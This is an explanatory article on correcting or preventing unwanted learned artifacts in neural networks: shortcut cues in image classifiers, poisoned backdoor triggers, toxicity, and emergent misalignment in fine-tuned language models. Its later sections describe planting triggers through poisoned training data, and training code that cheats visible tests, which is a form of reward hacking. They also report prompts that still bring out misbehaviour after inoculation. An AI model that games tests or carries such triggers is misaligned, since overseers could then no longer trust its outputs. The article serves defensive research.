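# Reactive and proactive model correction: removing an unwanted learned artifact after training or preventing it in advance

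## What a learned artifact is and when it can be corrected

Model correction means stopping a machine-learning model from relying on something it learned from its training data but should not use. The models discussed here are mostly neural networks, which consist of many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels of the examples in a dataset. This reinforces any pattern that predicts the labels, whether or not the network's makers intended it.

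An artifact is a feature, trigger or habit that a model has learned but should not rely on or show. Developers can prevent an artifact by changing the data or the training so that the model never learns it, or they can correct the model after training.

### Two artifacts in image classifiers

Researchers train classifiers on photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive. A classifier is a model that assigns each image to a class, in this case benign or malignant. Many of the benign images, but none of the malignant ones, show objects that *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes as band-aids. A network can therefore score well by treating a band-aid as evidence against melanoma.

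Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, identified the objects as colour calibration charts. These elliptical coloured patches appear in 46% of the benign images the team retrieved and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The team trained a standard image network on the archive and then pasted patches into malignant test images. The network then classified as benign 69.5% of the malignant images it had previously classified correctly. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, ran a similar test on a newer classifier and got 74.9%.

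But the network relied only partly on the patches. When Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over the patches in benign images, the network still classified 78.8% of those images correctly, so it had also learned something about lesions.

The other standard case comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compared an older type of image classifier with a deep neural network. Both performed very well on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a small copyright text near the edge. The older classifier could not identify the horse when the tag was cut out, and it changed its answer from "car" to "horse" when the tag was pasted onto a picture of a Ferrari. Removing the tag barely affected the deep network, so a flaw in the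 data does not lead every model to learn the same artifact. Researchers call behaviour like the older classifier's a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. "Shortcut learning" and "reliance on spurious correlations" mean much the same thing.

An artifact can be a general property of an image, such as its color, as well as an object in it. *From What to How* (2025) describes a melanoma detector that used redness as a sign of a harmless lesion. When the researchers made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose. Whether a feature is an artifact depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The background is irrelevant if the makers want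 to identify the bird's type, but it is the right evidence if they want to identify its habitat.

### Why a good test score hides the fault

Developers usually test a model on images held back from the collection that supplied the training data. If the patch is correlated with benign lesions in the training images, it is in the test images too, so relying on the patch improves the model's accuracy in testing as it did in training.

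Separating test inputs that contain the artifact (artifact samples) from those that do not (clean samples) exposes part of the problem. In the study by Nauta and colleagues, the network correctly classified 75.0% of all benign lesions in the test set, but only 53.7% when the patch images were excluded. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar gap for an uncorrected skin-lesion model, which was 87.5% accurate on patch images, 61.5% on clean ones and 79.0% overall.

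Such a gap overstates the artifact's effect, though. Nauta and colleagues' network correctly classified 99.9% of the benign lesions with patches and 78.8% of the same lesions after the patches were removed, still far above 53.7%. The team suggests that patches tend to occur in easier images.

A more exact method divides the data by class as well. With two classes and an artifact that is either present or absent, there are four groups. *HSFM* (2026) uses the standard measure of robustness, worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier serves worst:

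WGA(f) = min over groups g of Acc_g(f)

A dataset in Delzer and Bender (2026), *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, shows how far accuracy on rare groups can diverge from the average. It contains microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer metastases. The hospitals' images differ in tint. The researchers chose the images so that 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous samples from the other. On data with this mix, a classifier that used only the tint would be right 98% of the time but wrong on every image in the two rare groups.

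The network they trained came close to that. It scored 99.0% on the validation data, the images held back for choosing between model versions, but only 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of images from each group, which is little better than guessing. Its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%.

The measure needs examples from every group, but the skin archive has no malignant images with patches, so Nauta and colleagues had to create them. Otherwise, the test would have left out the group in which a mistake is most dangerous.

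### Where the artifact sits inside the network

A neural network processes an input in layers. The numbers that it computes at an inner layer for a given input are its activations. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, split the network f at such a layer. The part before the split is the feature extractor a, which turns an image x into a list of activations a(x). The part after it is the head f̃, which turns activations into a prediction:

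f(x) = f̃(a(x))

A layer's activations for one image are a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Researchers often assume that a concept such as "patch" corresponds to a direction in that space, called a concept activation vector (CAV). The CAV points from the activations of inputs without the concept to those of inputs with it.

There are two usual ways to compute this concept direction. The older one trains a simple linear classifier to separate the activations of artifact samples from those of clean samples, and takes the classifier's weights as the direction. The newer one, as Delzer and Bender describe it, divides the covariance between the activations and the artifact label q by the variance of q:

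v = cov[a, q] / σ²_q

Since q is 1 for artifact samples and 0 for clean ones, the result is the average activation of the artifact samples minus that of the clean samples. Both sets should come from the same class, because otherwise the direction also includes the difference between benign and malignant lesions, which the network needs.

Subtracting an artifact's direction removes the artifact without affecting the network's other concepts only if their directions are at right angles to the artifact's. When directions overlap, which is called entanglement, changing one concept also changes the other. The resulting loss of correct behaviour is called collateral damage.

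The split also gives a possible reason to repair a finished model. *HSFM* starts from the idea that these failures often come from the decision rule learned on top of the features, while the features still contain the useful information. If so, a repair can leave most of the network unchanged.

### How makers find an artifact

One tool is the relevance heatmap, an overlay that marks which parts of an image contributed most to a prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues produce theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed to the next layer. The total stays the same, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score. For the older horse classifier, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over the source tag.

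A heatmap explains one prediction, and nobody can study thousands of them by eye. The same team therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a heatmap for every image of interest, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and applies spectral clustering. This technique finds groups in a network of pairwise similarities. Large gaps in the eigenvalues indicate well-separated clusters, and a person then inspects those few clusters. On the horse pictures, SpRAy found four strategies: one used the horse and rider, one used hurdles and other riding equipment, and two used the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures.

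SpRAy also revealed a problem that the researchers had missed when they manually inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes. The deep network, which had seemed sound on horses, recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the image borders to make the pictures square. A person must still decide which strategies are legitimate, and Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggles when few images break the pattern.

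### Four points of intervention

Once makers know of an artifact, they can act at four points, listed here in the order in which a model's development reaches them.

| Point | What changes | Example for the skin patches |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training examples | Paint over the patches before training |
| Training | The objective or procedure | Penalise the network for giving importance to the patch |
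| Activations of the finished model | The numbers at an inner layer while the model runs | Subtract the patch direction |
| Weights of the finished model | The stored weights | Train the last layer further on balanced examples |

Changing the data or the training counts as prevention, while changing a finished model's activations or weights counts as correction after training. The literature divides methods differently. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts remedies by dataset, model and inference time (when the model is in use), and its "model" category includes both new training objectives and the pruning of finished networks. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) sorts them into data, training and post-training.

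The same technique can also be used before or after a model learns an artifact. Group distributionally robust optimization, which gives extra weight to the groups with the highest error, normally replaces standard training from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already learned the artifact. Prevention and correction after training therefore differ in when the makers act, and comparing two techniques does not necessarily compare early and late action.

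### Two meanings of "reactive"

In the ordinary sense, a reactive correction follows the discovery of a fault, and a proactive one comes before the model has learned it. Bareeva and colleagues instead call a correction reactive if it operates only under certain conditions, for example when a test finds the artifact in the image or when the model predicts a class associated with it. They call methods that suppress the artifact in every input "non-reactive", even though those methods also work on a finished model.

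Global suppression removes the artifact's direction from the activations of every input, so it is reactive in the ordinary sense but not in theirs. "Correction after training" is a less ambiguous name for the ordinary sense, and "conditional suppression" is a less ambiguous name for theirs.

Bareeva and colleagues' central claim is that conditional suppression harms clean samples less than global suppression does. Their main experiments compare uncorrected networks with globally and conditionally suppressed versions of the same networks, none of which learned from cleaned data. A good result for conditional suppression is therefore a reason to choose it over global suppression once a model is finished, but not a reason to leave the artifact in the training data and deal with it later.

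### Four kinds of artifact

The patch and the source tag are spurious cues. They correlate with the label by accident, so a model that relies on them can make errors on images where the correlation no longer holds. Other artifacts differ from these in ways that affect which remedy to choose.

An attacker can plant a trigger by adding a few altered examples to the training data, each with a visual mark and the label the attacker wants. The model then behaves normally until the mark appears, so ordinary tests don't reveal the trigger. Bareeva and colleagues planted one in a set of synthetic bird pictures by inserting a green box into a third of one class's training images and labeling those images as the other class.

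Unwanted traits, such as a tendency to flatter the user, arise mainly in language models. Such a trait can appear in responses to almost any input, so there may be no mark to look for and no obvious set of clean samples.

Unwanted knowledge differs from other learned artifacts because it need not be false or accidental. A language model that can explain how to make a weapon may have learned accurate facts from accurate texts. Its developers have difficulty removing those facts without also removing related, ordinary knowledge of chemistry or biology.

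Conditional suppression is most naturally suited to spurious cues and triggers because it depends on a test that detects when the artifact is present. Results from image classifiers may therefore not apply to traits and knowledge.

### The opening case for each side

Bareeva and colleagues give the main practical arguments for correcting after training. Retraining and fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) require access to the training data and often take too much computation to be practical for large models. Cleaning the data takes a lot of manual work and can introduce new biases. Retraining can also strengthen other shortcuts that nobody has labelled. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) adds that developers in medical imaging increasingly train only a small head on top of a frozen image encoder, a feature extractor whose weights they leave unchanged,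 so they cannot use methods that change how the encoder learns.

How much the effort of retraining matters depends on the model. Nauta and colleagues retrained only the final layers of a modest network for ten passes through the data, which took little compute. Most of the extra work went into locating the patches and training a second model to paint over them. Retraining would be a much larger share of the work for a model whose original training took months on someone else's computers.

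The case for prevention is simpler because a network that never learned the artifact has no direction to suppress, no artifact for a test to miss and no entangled concept to damage. But many remedies require developers to know the artifact in advance, and they would probably not think to list "blue padding around aeroplanes" before training.

Suppression also requires knowing what the artifact is, because computing a concept direction takes examples with and without it. But developers who wait until after training can examine the finished model, and heatmaps can show them what to look for. They can then prevent the artifact in a second model by cleaning the data and training again, as Nauta and colleagues did with the skin patches.

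## Removing the artifact from the training data

The most direct way to prevent a model from learning the artifact is to change the data so that the artifact no longer predicts the label, and then train a new model. The procedure has four steps.

1. Find the affected samples. People can label them by hand, or they can train a first model on the uncleaned data and use its heatmaps, activations or mistakes as a guide.
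2. Change the data. Developers can delete samples, mask the artifact inside them, rebalance the dataset so that samples which contradict the shortcut count for more, or augment it with edited copies in which the artifact varies independently of the label.
3. Train a fresh model on the result. The first model's weights already contain the artifact.
4. Test the new model on data in which the artifact and the label are unrelated.

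Developers who use a first model to find the artifact pay for at least two rounds of training.

### Masking a watermark

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, tried the procedure on 5,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They stamped a watermark on every training image of the digit 6 and trained small networks on the altered dataset. They did this with three watermarks: a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, a dotted line whose position varied, and a small signature in the bottom right corner.

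Their method, DictXAI, describes each image as a sum of patterns from a dictionary. Given an image x and patterns d₁ to d_K, it looks for the coefficients α that minimise

½ ‖Σ α_j d_j − x‖² + λ Σ |α_j|

The first term keeps the sum close to the image. The second pushes most coefficients to zero, so a few patterns account for the whole image. In this experiment the dictionary had 400 patterns, which the researchers learned from the watermarked images. DictXAI then divides the network's output score among the patterns, as a heatmap divides it among pixels.

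The team ranked the patterns by how much of their relevance fell on the watermark, subtracted the highest-ranked ones from the training images and trained again. In the test images, the watermark appeared on 20% of digits, regardless of class. Compared with networks given watermark-free images, accuracy at the best setting was 0.7 percentage points lower for the stripe, 0.2 points lower for the signature and equal for the dotted line. This required removing 1.0% to 5.8% of the dictionary. Masking individual pixels chosen from ordinary heatmaps required removing more, 5.7% to 9.6% of the pixels, and left grey areas with sharp edges.

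Networks retrained using four other ways of choosing and removing parts of the image did no better than the uncorrected network on the stripe and the dotted line. Some of these methods visibly distorted the digits. The heatmaps suggest that the retrained networks then relied on traces of the masking, so a crude mask can replace the old artifact with a new one.

The experiment tests removal better than discovery, because the researchers supplied the exact position of the watermark in place of a human reviewer. The best setting is also the one that scored highest on the test images. It is unclear whether the corrected networks were trained from scratch. The main text says they were, but the supplementary notes describe ten further passes of training for the original networks, which would make this a correction after training that uses cleaned data. Either way, cleaning the dataset protects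 every model later trained on it, whereas suppressing a direction protects only one network.

### Deleting poisoned images

When an attacker has planted a trigger in some of the training images, those images are worthless to the developer, so deleting them is the obvious choice, but they are hard to find. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who has 30 trusted images of each class but does not know the trigger, the class the attacker is targeting, or even whether there was an attack.

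The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data and records its activations for every image. The method then approximates each image's activations as a weighted average of the activations of trusted images from the same class, and subtracts this approximation to leave the part that the average doesn't capture. A large remainder alone doesn't show that an image contains a trigger, since an unusual but genuine photograph also leaves one. The method therefore looks for a class in which many remainders point in the same direction, as they would if the images shared a trigger, and flags the images in that class that lie furthest along that direction.

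Yang and colleagues tested this on three image collections against up to twelve kinds of attack. In each collection, the method flagged on average more than 99.5% of the poisoned images and fewer than 2% of the clean ones. They then deleted the flagged images and trained new networks from scratch. For comparison, they also trained networks after deleting the same number of images from each class at random, and after deleting exactly the poisoned images. The table gives the attack's success rate, followed by accuracy on clean images of the targeted class, both in percent.

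| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images deleted | 93.56 / 92.55 | 66.52 / 74.78 | 59.59 / 67.56 |
| Flagged images deleted | 0.54 / 92.95 | 0.08 / 86.33 | 0.12 / 85.78 |
| Exactly the poisoned images deleted | 1.11 / 95.26 | 0.20 / 89.89 | 1.12 / 88.22 |
| Never poisoned | – / 92.80 | – / 87.00 | – / 82.00 |

Deleting the right images disabled the trigger, but deleting images at random did not, so the effect was not due to having less data. Overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of that of networks trained on unpoisoned data.

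Accuracy on the targeted class was 2 to 4 points lower than with perfect deletion, probably because of the false alarms. These averaged 0.43% on CIFAR-100, or roughly 200 images, and the method deletes images only from classes it finds suspicious. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if all the false alarms fell in the targeted class, it would lose about two fifths of its genuine examples. Some of the gap may be chance, because perfect deletion also beat training on never-poisoned data by 2 to 6 points, which removing poison cannot explain.

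The low rate also depends on the step that singles out suspicious classes. When the researchers left it out, the method flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images. That step relies on the attacker targeting a single class, which then stands out from the others.

### Rebalancing instead of deleting

When training images contain a spurious cue, developers can give more weight to the images that contradict the shortcut. Deleting every affected image is rarely sensible. For example, nearly half of the benign images in the skin archive contain a patch, but they still show real lesions.

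The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes a simple way to find many of these exceptions without background labels. Kumar blurred every training image and flagged those for which a fully trained network's prediction changed. The network classifies typical images by a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", but has to memorise the exceptions one by one, and memorised predictions change easily when the image is altered.

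Blurring flagged about 70% of the exceptions, against 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. But the typical images are so numerous that 293 of the 462 flags were still wrong. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, drawing equally often from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points for landbirds on land and by 0.1 points for waterbirds on water.

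False alarms did little harm here because a wrongly flagged image stays in the training set with its correct label. By Kumar's figures, a flagged landbird appears in training eight or nine times as often as an unflagged one, so a false alarm wastes some training on an ordinary picture. Missing an exception does more harm, because the unflagged image is then drawn less often than before. With deletion, false alarms are the more harmful error for genuine images, because each one removes a correct example, and the loss is worst in a small class or a rare group. A developer with an imprecise detector is therefore safer reweighting than deleting. Reweighting is not an option for a planted trigger, because the poisoned images must be removed.

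Kumar's result comes from one dataset and one training run, and the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026), ordinary training with balanced classes already reaches 81.15% on Waterbirds, slightly more than Kumar's corrected network.

### Keeping a tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi delete far more than anyone would by accident. They keep 10% of the training images and then train in the ordinary way. Their selection method first trains a deliberately biased network. After each pass through the data, it gives more weight to the images that this network already finds easy:

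weight of image i = exp(−loss of image i / median loss)

Networks tend to learn simple cues first, and the method uses this to push a biased network further towards the shortcut. A second network then trains with the biased network's predictions added to its own, so it has to learn what the shortcut leaves unexplained. Each network's average loss on an image over the whole of training gives a difficulty score, which approximates how far the network must memorise the image and takes little compute to calculate. The biased network's score measures how hard the image is to classify using the shortcut, and the second network's score measures how hard the real object is to recognise. The method first keeps images that are hard for the biased network, then fills the remaining places from the rest according to the difficulty of the object.

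The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. In Coloured MNIST, the label correlates with the digit's colour, and the other three datasets have misleading backgrounds.

| Dataset | All training data | Random 10% | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.15 | 62.15 | 91.91 |
| Coloured MNIST | 56.61 | 1.82 | 83.37 |
| MetaShift | 73.15 | 65.97 | 79.40 |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.00 | 51.07 | 84.27 |

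Deleting 90% of a dataset can help if most of the deleted examples repeat the shortcut. But average accuracy fell from 97.97% to 92.83% on Waterbirds and by about 2 points on MetaShift, while rising on the other two datasets.

Other selection rules are much less reliable. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of scoring images or texts, and several ways of choosing among them, on ten datasets. Keeping the easiest samples tends to discard the exceptions to the shortcut, because the easy samples are those that fit it. Training on 40% of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 30.2% with the easiest images by a common difficulty score, 58.2% with random images and 74.6% with the hardest. On a dataset of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, the order was reversed, with 79.0% for the easiest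 and 38.3% for the hardest.

A less biased subset did not always produce a more robust classifier. In very small subsets, the hardest samples were the least tied to the shortcut, yet classifiers trained on them were often worse than those trained on randomly chosen samples. Even with equal numbers from every group, picking the hardest samples in each gave no benefit and sometimes did harm. Dharmasiri and colleagues point out that mislabelled images, and unusual ones that teach a network nothing general, also receive high difficulty scores. They advise favouring difficult samples only if the subset is large enough for a classifier trained on it to match the average accuracy of one trained on a random subset.

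### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

All of these experiments concern one known shortcut at a time, but real photographs contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called UrbanCars to study multiple shortcuts together. Each picture shows a car on a background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars. The background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of the training images, independently. Both cues therefore match in 90.25% of these images, and both mislead in 0.25%.

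"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" reports that methods designed to combat shortcuts often reduced a model's reliance on one shortcut but increased its reliance on another. The same trade-off appeared among background, texture and watermark in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Nobody had planted the watermark; many of the training pictures of cartons carry Chinese text across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or its contact person. Laying similar text over ImageNet's validation images reduced a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average fall across the models of the time was 10.7 points. The validation pictures of cartons have no such text, so the ordinary test had not revealed that models relied on it.

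A simple model explains how a repair can do this. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, considers a linear classifier with one genuine cue and several shortcuts. Each cue has a strength s, which depends on how reliably it predicts the label in training. Randomising a shortcut by editing the images brings its weight to zero. The classifier is then right about a group of images exactly when

s_genuine + (sum of s for remaining shortcuts that agree with the label) − (sum of s for remaining shortcuts that disagree) > 0

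Suppose that the genuine cue has strength 1.0, the background 0.8 and the object 1.2. On images where only the object misleads, the total is 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, and the classifier is right. If developers randomise the background, the total falls to −0.2 and the classifier gets these images wrong, because the background no longer offsets the misleading object. But the worst case, in which both shortcuts mislead, improves from −1.0 to −0.2. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as developers deal with more shortcuts, even when accuracy falls for particular groups. If the developers had started with the object, the worst total would have been 0.2 and the classifier would have been right on every group. It is therefore better to remove the strongest shortcut first, and developers need not remove them all.

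Alavi reports that deep networks trained on synthetic and real images follow the same pattern, but the exact rule holds only for the linear model.

The same analysis shows how much harm faulty edits can do. Automatic editors sometimes alter the object, for example by changing the bird along with its background, and a faulty edit that passes inspection enters the training set with the wrong label. The tolerable share of such edits depends on which shortcuts remain in the data. If the genuine cue is right 95% of the time and no shortcuts are left, Alavi's formula allows just under half of the edits to be faulty. With one remaining shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the limit is about 5.6%. In a simulation with otherwise noiseless data, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the classifier had fitted it. Regularisation, which discourages a model from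 fitting every example exactly, restored some tolerance.

These results also limit what the final test can prove. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that such a test confirms that the model avoids the shortcuts its makers knew about, but not that it now uses the right features.

### When cleaner data makes later correction harder

Developers of language models commonly filter toxic text out of the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this makes the remaining toxicity harder to correct later. The paper's starting point is that a network has to represent more concepts than its activation space has dimensions. A concept that is rare in the data may therefore become entangled with more common ones, sharing a direction with them, so that suppressing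 it damages them too.

They measure the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here each v is a concept direction of length one. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. The team measured this in a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, where some overlap is unavoidable. When they made a third of the features rare in the training data, those features were more entangled than the rest. As the team restored the missing data, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average.

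They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They used the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text, for every version and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. Toxic text made up 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice.

In these larger models, the team trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to recognise toxic text from the activations of each attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text. They did not measure entanglement itself. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the one trained with none. The model trained with toxic text also had more heads with especially high accuracy, a more useful difference because the correction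 that followed acts on the best 30 heads.

That correction was steering, which shifts the activations along a concept direction as the model generates text, in this case away from toxicity. The researchers had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Perspective API, an automatic rating service, scored the continuations from 0 to 100, where higher means more toxic. The last column of the table gives the loss on ordinary web text, which measures general ability (lower is better).

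| Toxic share of training text | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

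The model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without steering, but less toxic when both were steered at the same strength, whatever that strength was. The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. At higher proportions, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

The pattern also appeared with other corrections. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, brought the ToxiGen score to 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the model with 10% toxic text. The difference was much smaller with ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, which gave scores of 39.27 and 37.62. With strong steering, adversarial prompts drew harmful answers from the 10% model 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the clean model.

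Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by 0.28. This complicates the explanation, because if toxicity were simply less entangled in the 10% model, the same steering should raise its loss less. It is fairer to compare the models at similar loss, with medium steering for the 10% model (2.85) and strong steering for the clean one (2.88). The 10% model then does far better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33).

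The experiment is also small. The models were trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than commercial models, and Li and colleagues advise developers to experiment to find the right proportion of toxic data for their own models. All of the toxicity scores come from one automatic rater, which may miss hostility in polite language and may rate harmless text as toxic because it contains offensive words. The benefit also depends on steering, without which the 10% model is more toxic than a model trained on filtered data. This matters most for developers who publish their weights, because anyone can then run the model without steering.

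## Blocking the artifact while the model trains

Developers cannot always clean the data without losing what they want from it. A programming example may show both good documentation and a security hole, and if most of the examples do, deleting them leaves little to learn from. In other cases, every example is accurate and the unwanted habit is a side effect of training on them. In both cases, developers have to keep the data and influence what the model learns from it.

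Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning language models, and much of it concerns emergent misalignment. A model with this problem was trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, and tends to give harmful answers to unrelated questions too.

### Adding the trait to the activations

Preventative steering adds the direction of the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, and stops adding it once training ends. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, write the change as

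h̃ = h + εv

where h is the activation at one layer, v is the trait's direction and ε is the strength. To find v for an "evil" trait, the researchers have the model answer the same questions under an instruction to be evil and under a neutral one. They keep the pairs in which only the first answer is evil and compute the concept direction from these as a difference of averages. The result, called a persona vector, stays fixed while fine-tuning changes the weights.

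Steering at use, as in the toxicity experiment, instead subtracts v whenever the finished model runs.

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about seven billion weights, on 4,681 malicious answers. Another language model then rated how evil the model's replies to new questions were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 0, and the model fine-tuned without steering scored 91.7. Preventative steering lowered the score to 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. Steering with a random vector of the same length as v barely lowered it.

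### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting achieves a similar effect by changing the training prompts. Developers add an instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour, leave the answers as they are, and remove the instruction when the model is in use. Two groups developed it at the same time. Wichers and colleagues describe preventative steering as a variant that changes activations instead of prompts.

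In one experiment, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on programming answers that cheat. For example, when the task is to write a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, the answer is a function that always returns 2, which passes the one visible test. The team added an instruction to the training prompts to write code that works only on the visible test. This model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same answers without the instruction. With two of the instruction's four wordings, it also beat the original model, although every training answer was a cheat. It had probably still learned correct syntax and how to follow the format from those answers.

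Another of their experiments most closely resembles the skin-patch case. The team trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using only reviews in which a mention of ambiance went with a rating of 3 or 4 and its absence with a rating of 2 or less. The test reviews had the opposite pattern. With the best wording, an instruction during training to rate reviews higher if they mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the skewed data. Instructions about an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, did much worse. The method can therefore block a spurious cue, but only in a model that takes instructions, which an ordinary image classifier does not.

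Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inoculation Prompting* that the effect can be selective. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, and often still in capitals.

Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly affect how well it works. In a test on sycophancy (a tendency to agree with or flatter the user), Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". They recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the behaviour in the model before fine-tuning. In four of five cases, the correlation between this strength and success was at least 0.57.

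That rule also suggests when the method will fail. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports failures with a cipher the model did not yet know, hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and a base model that followed instructions poorly. The paper replaces the prompt with a small add-on trained to produce the trait.

Some prompts can also still bring out the trait after inoculation. Tan and colleagues brought out misalignment in inoculated models with various instructions, including "You write secure code". Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when told to. A model can therefore score well under ordinary prompts and still misbehave under a particular one.

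### Why supplying a trait can stop the model learning it

Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text. A well-behaved model gives malicious answers a low probability, so training on them produces a high loss, and one way to reduce it is for the model to become more malicious in general. If an instruction already makes such answers likely, there is less loss to reduce by changing the weights. Tan and colleagues describe this technique, called inoculation, as making the data less surprising.

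Grant and colleagues found that this account fits prompts better than steering. Before training, the average loss on the malicious answers was 3.70. Inoculation prompts reduced it to 3.36. Steering at ε = 2 raised it to 3.97 but still blocked much of the trait.

To explain this, they measured the direction in which training pushes the activations:

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

Here L is the loss. C is positive when training pushes the activations further towards the trait and negative when it pushes them away. C was 0.0122 with no defence, 0.0023 with inoculation prompts and −0.0214 with steering. At ε = 2, the steering vector adds more of the trait than the model needs to fit the training answers, so training shifts the weights away from the trait to compensate. This shift remains after the developers remove the vector.

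The two measurements are connected. Because steering adds εv at every position in the text,

dL/dε = Σ ⟨∂L/∂h, v⟩

so as the strength rises, the loss reaches its minimum where the total push along v changes sign. In this model the minimum was at about ε = 0.75. Beyond that point the loss rises and training pushes against the trait.

The researchers also forced the push in one direction or the other, without steering. When they forced it away from the trait, the evil score after one round of training on malicious data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing it towards the trait on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7. The push therefore matters, but it is not the whole explanation, because removing it during preventative steering raised the score only from 23.6 to 43.2, and removing it during inoculation made no difference.

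The two methods differ most on a trait that the model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model that scored 91.7 for evil and trained it further on malicious data. It ended 61.0 points below an undefended copy with steering, but only 0.7 points below with inoculation prompts. For a milder existing trait, the gap averaged 4.8 points with single fixed prompts and was 28.2 points with steering. Preventative steering can therefore also correct a trained model if the developers are willing to fine-tune it again. Inoculation is mainly useful before the model has learned the trait.

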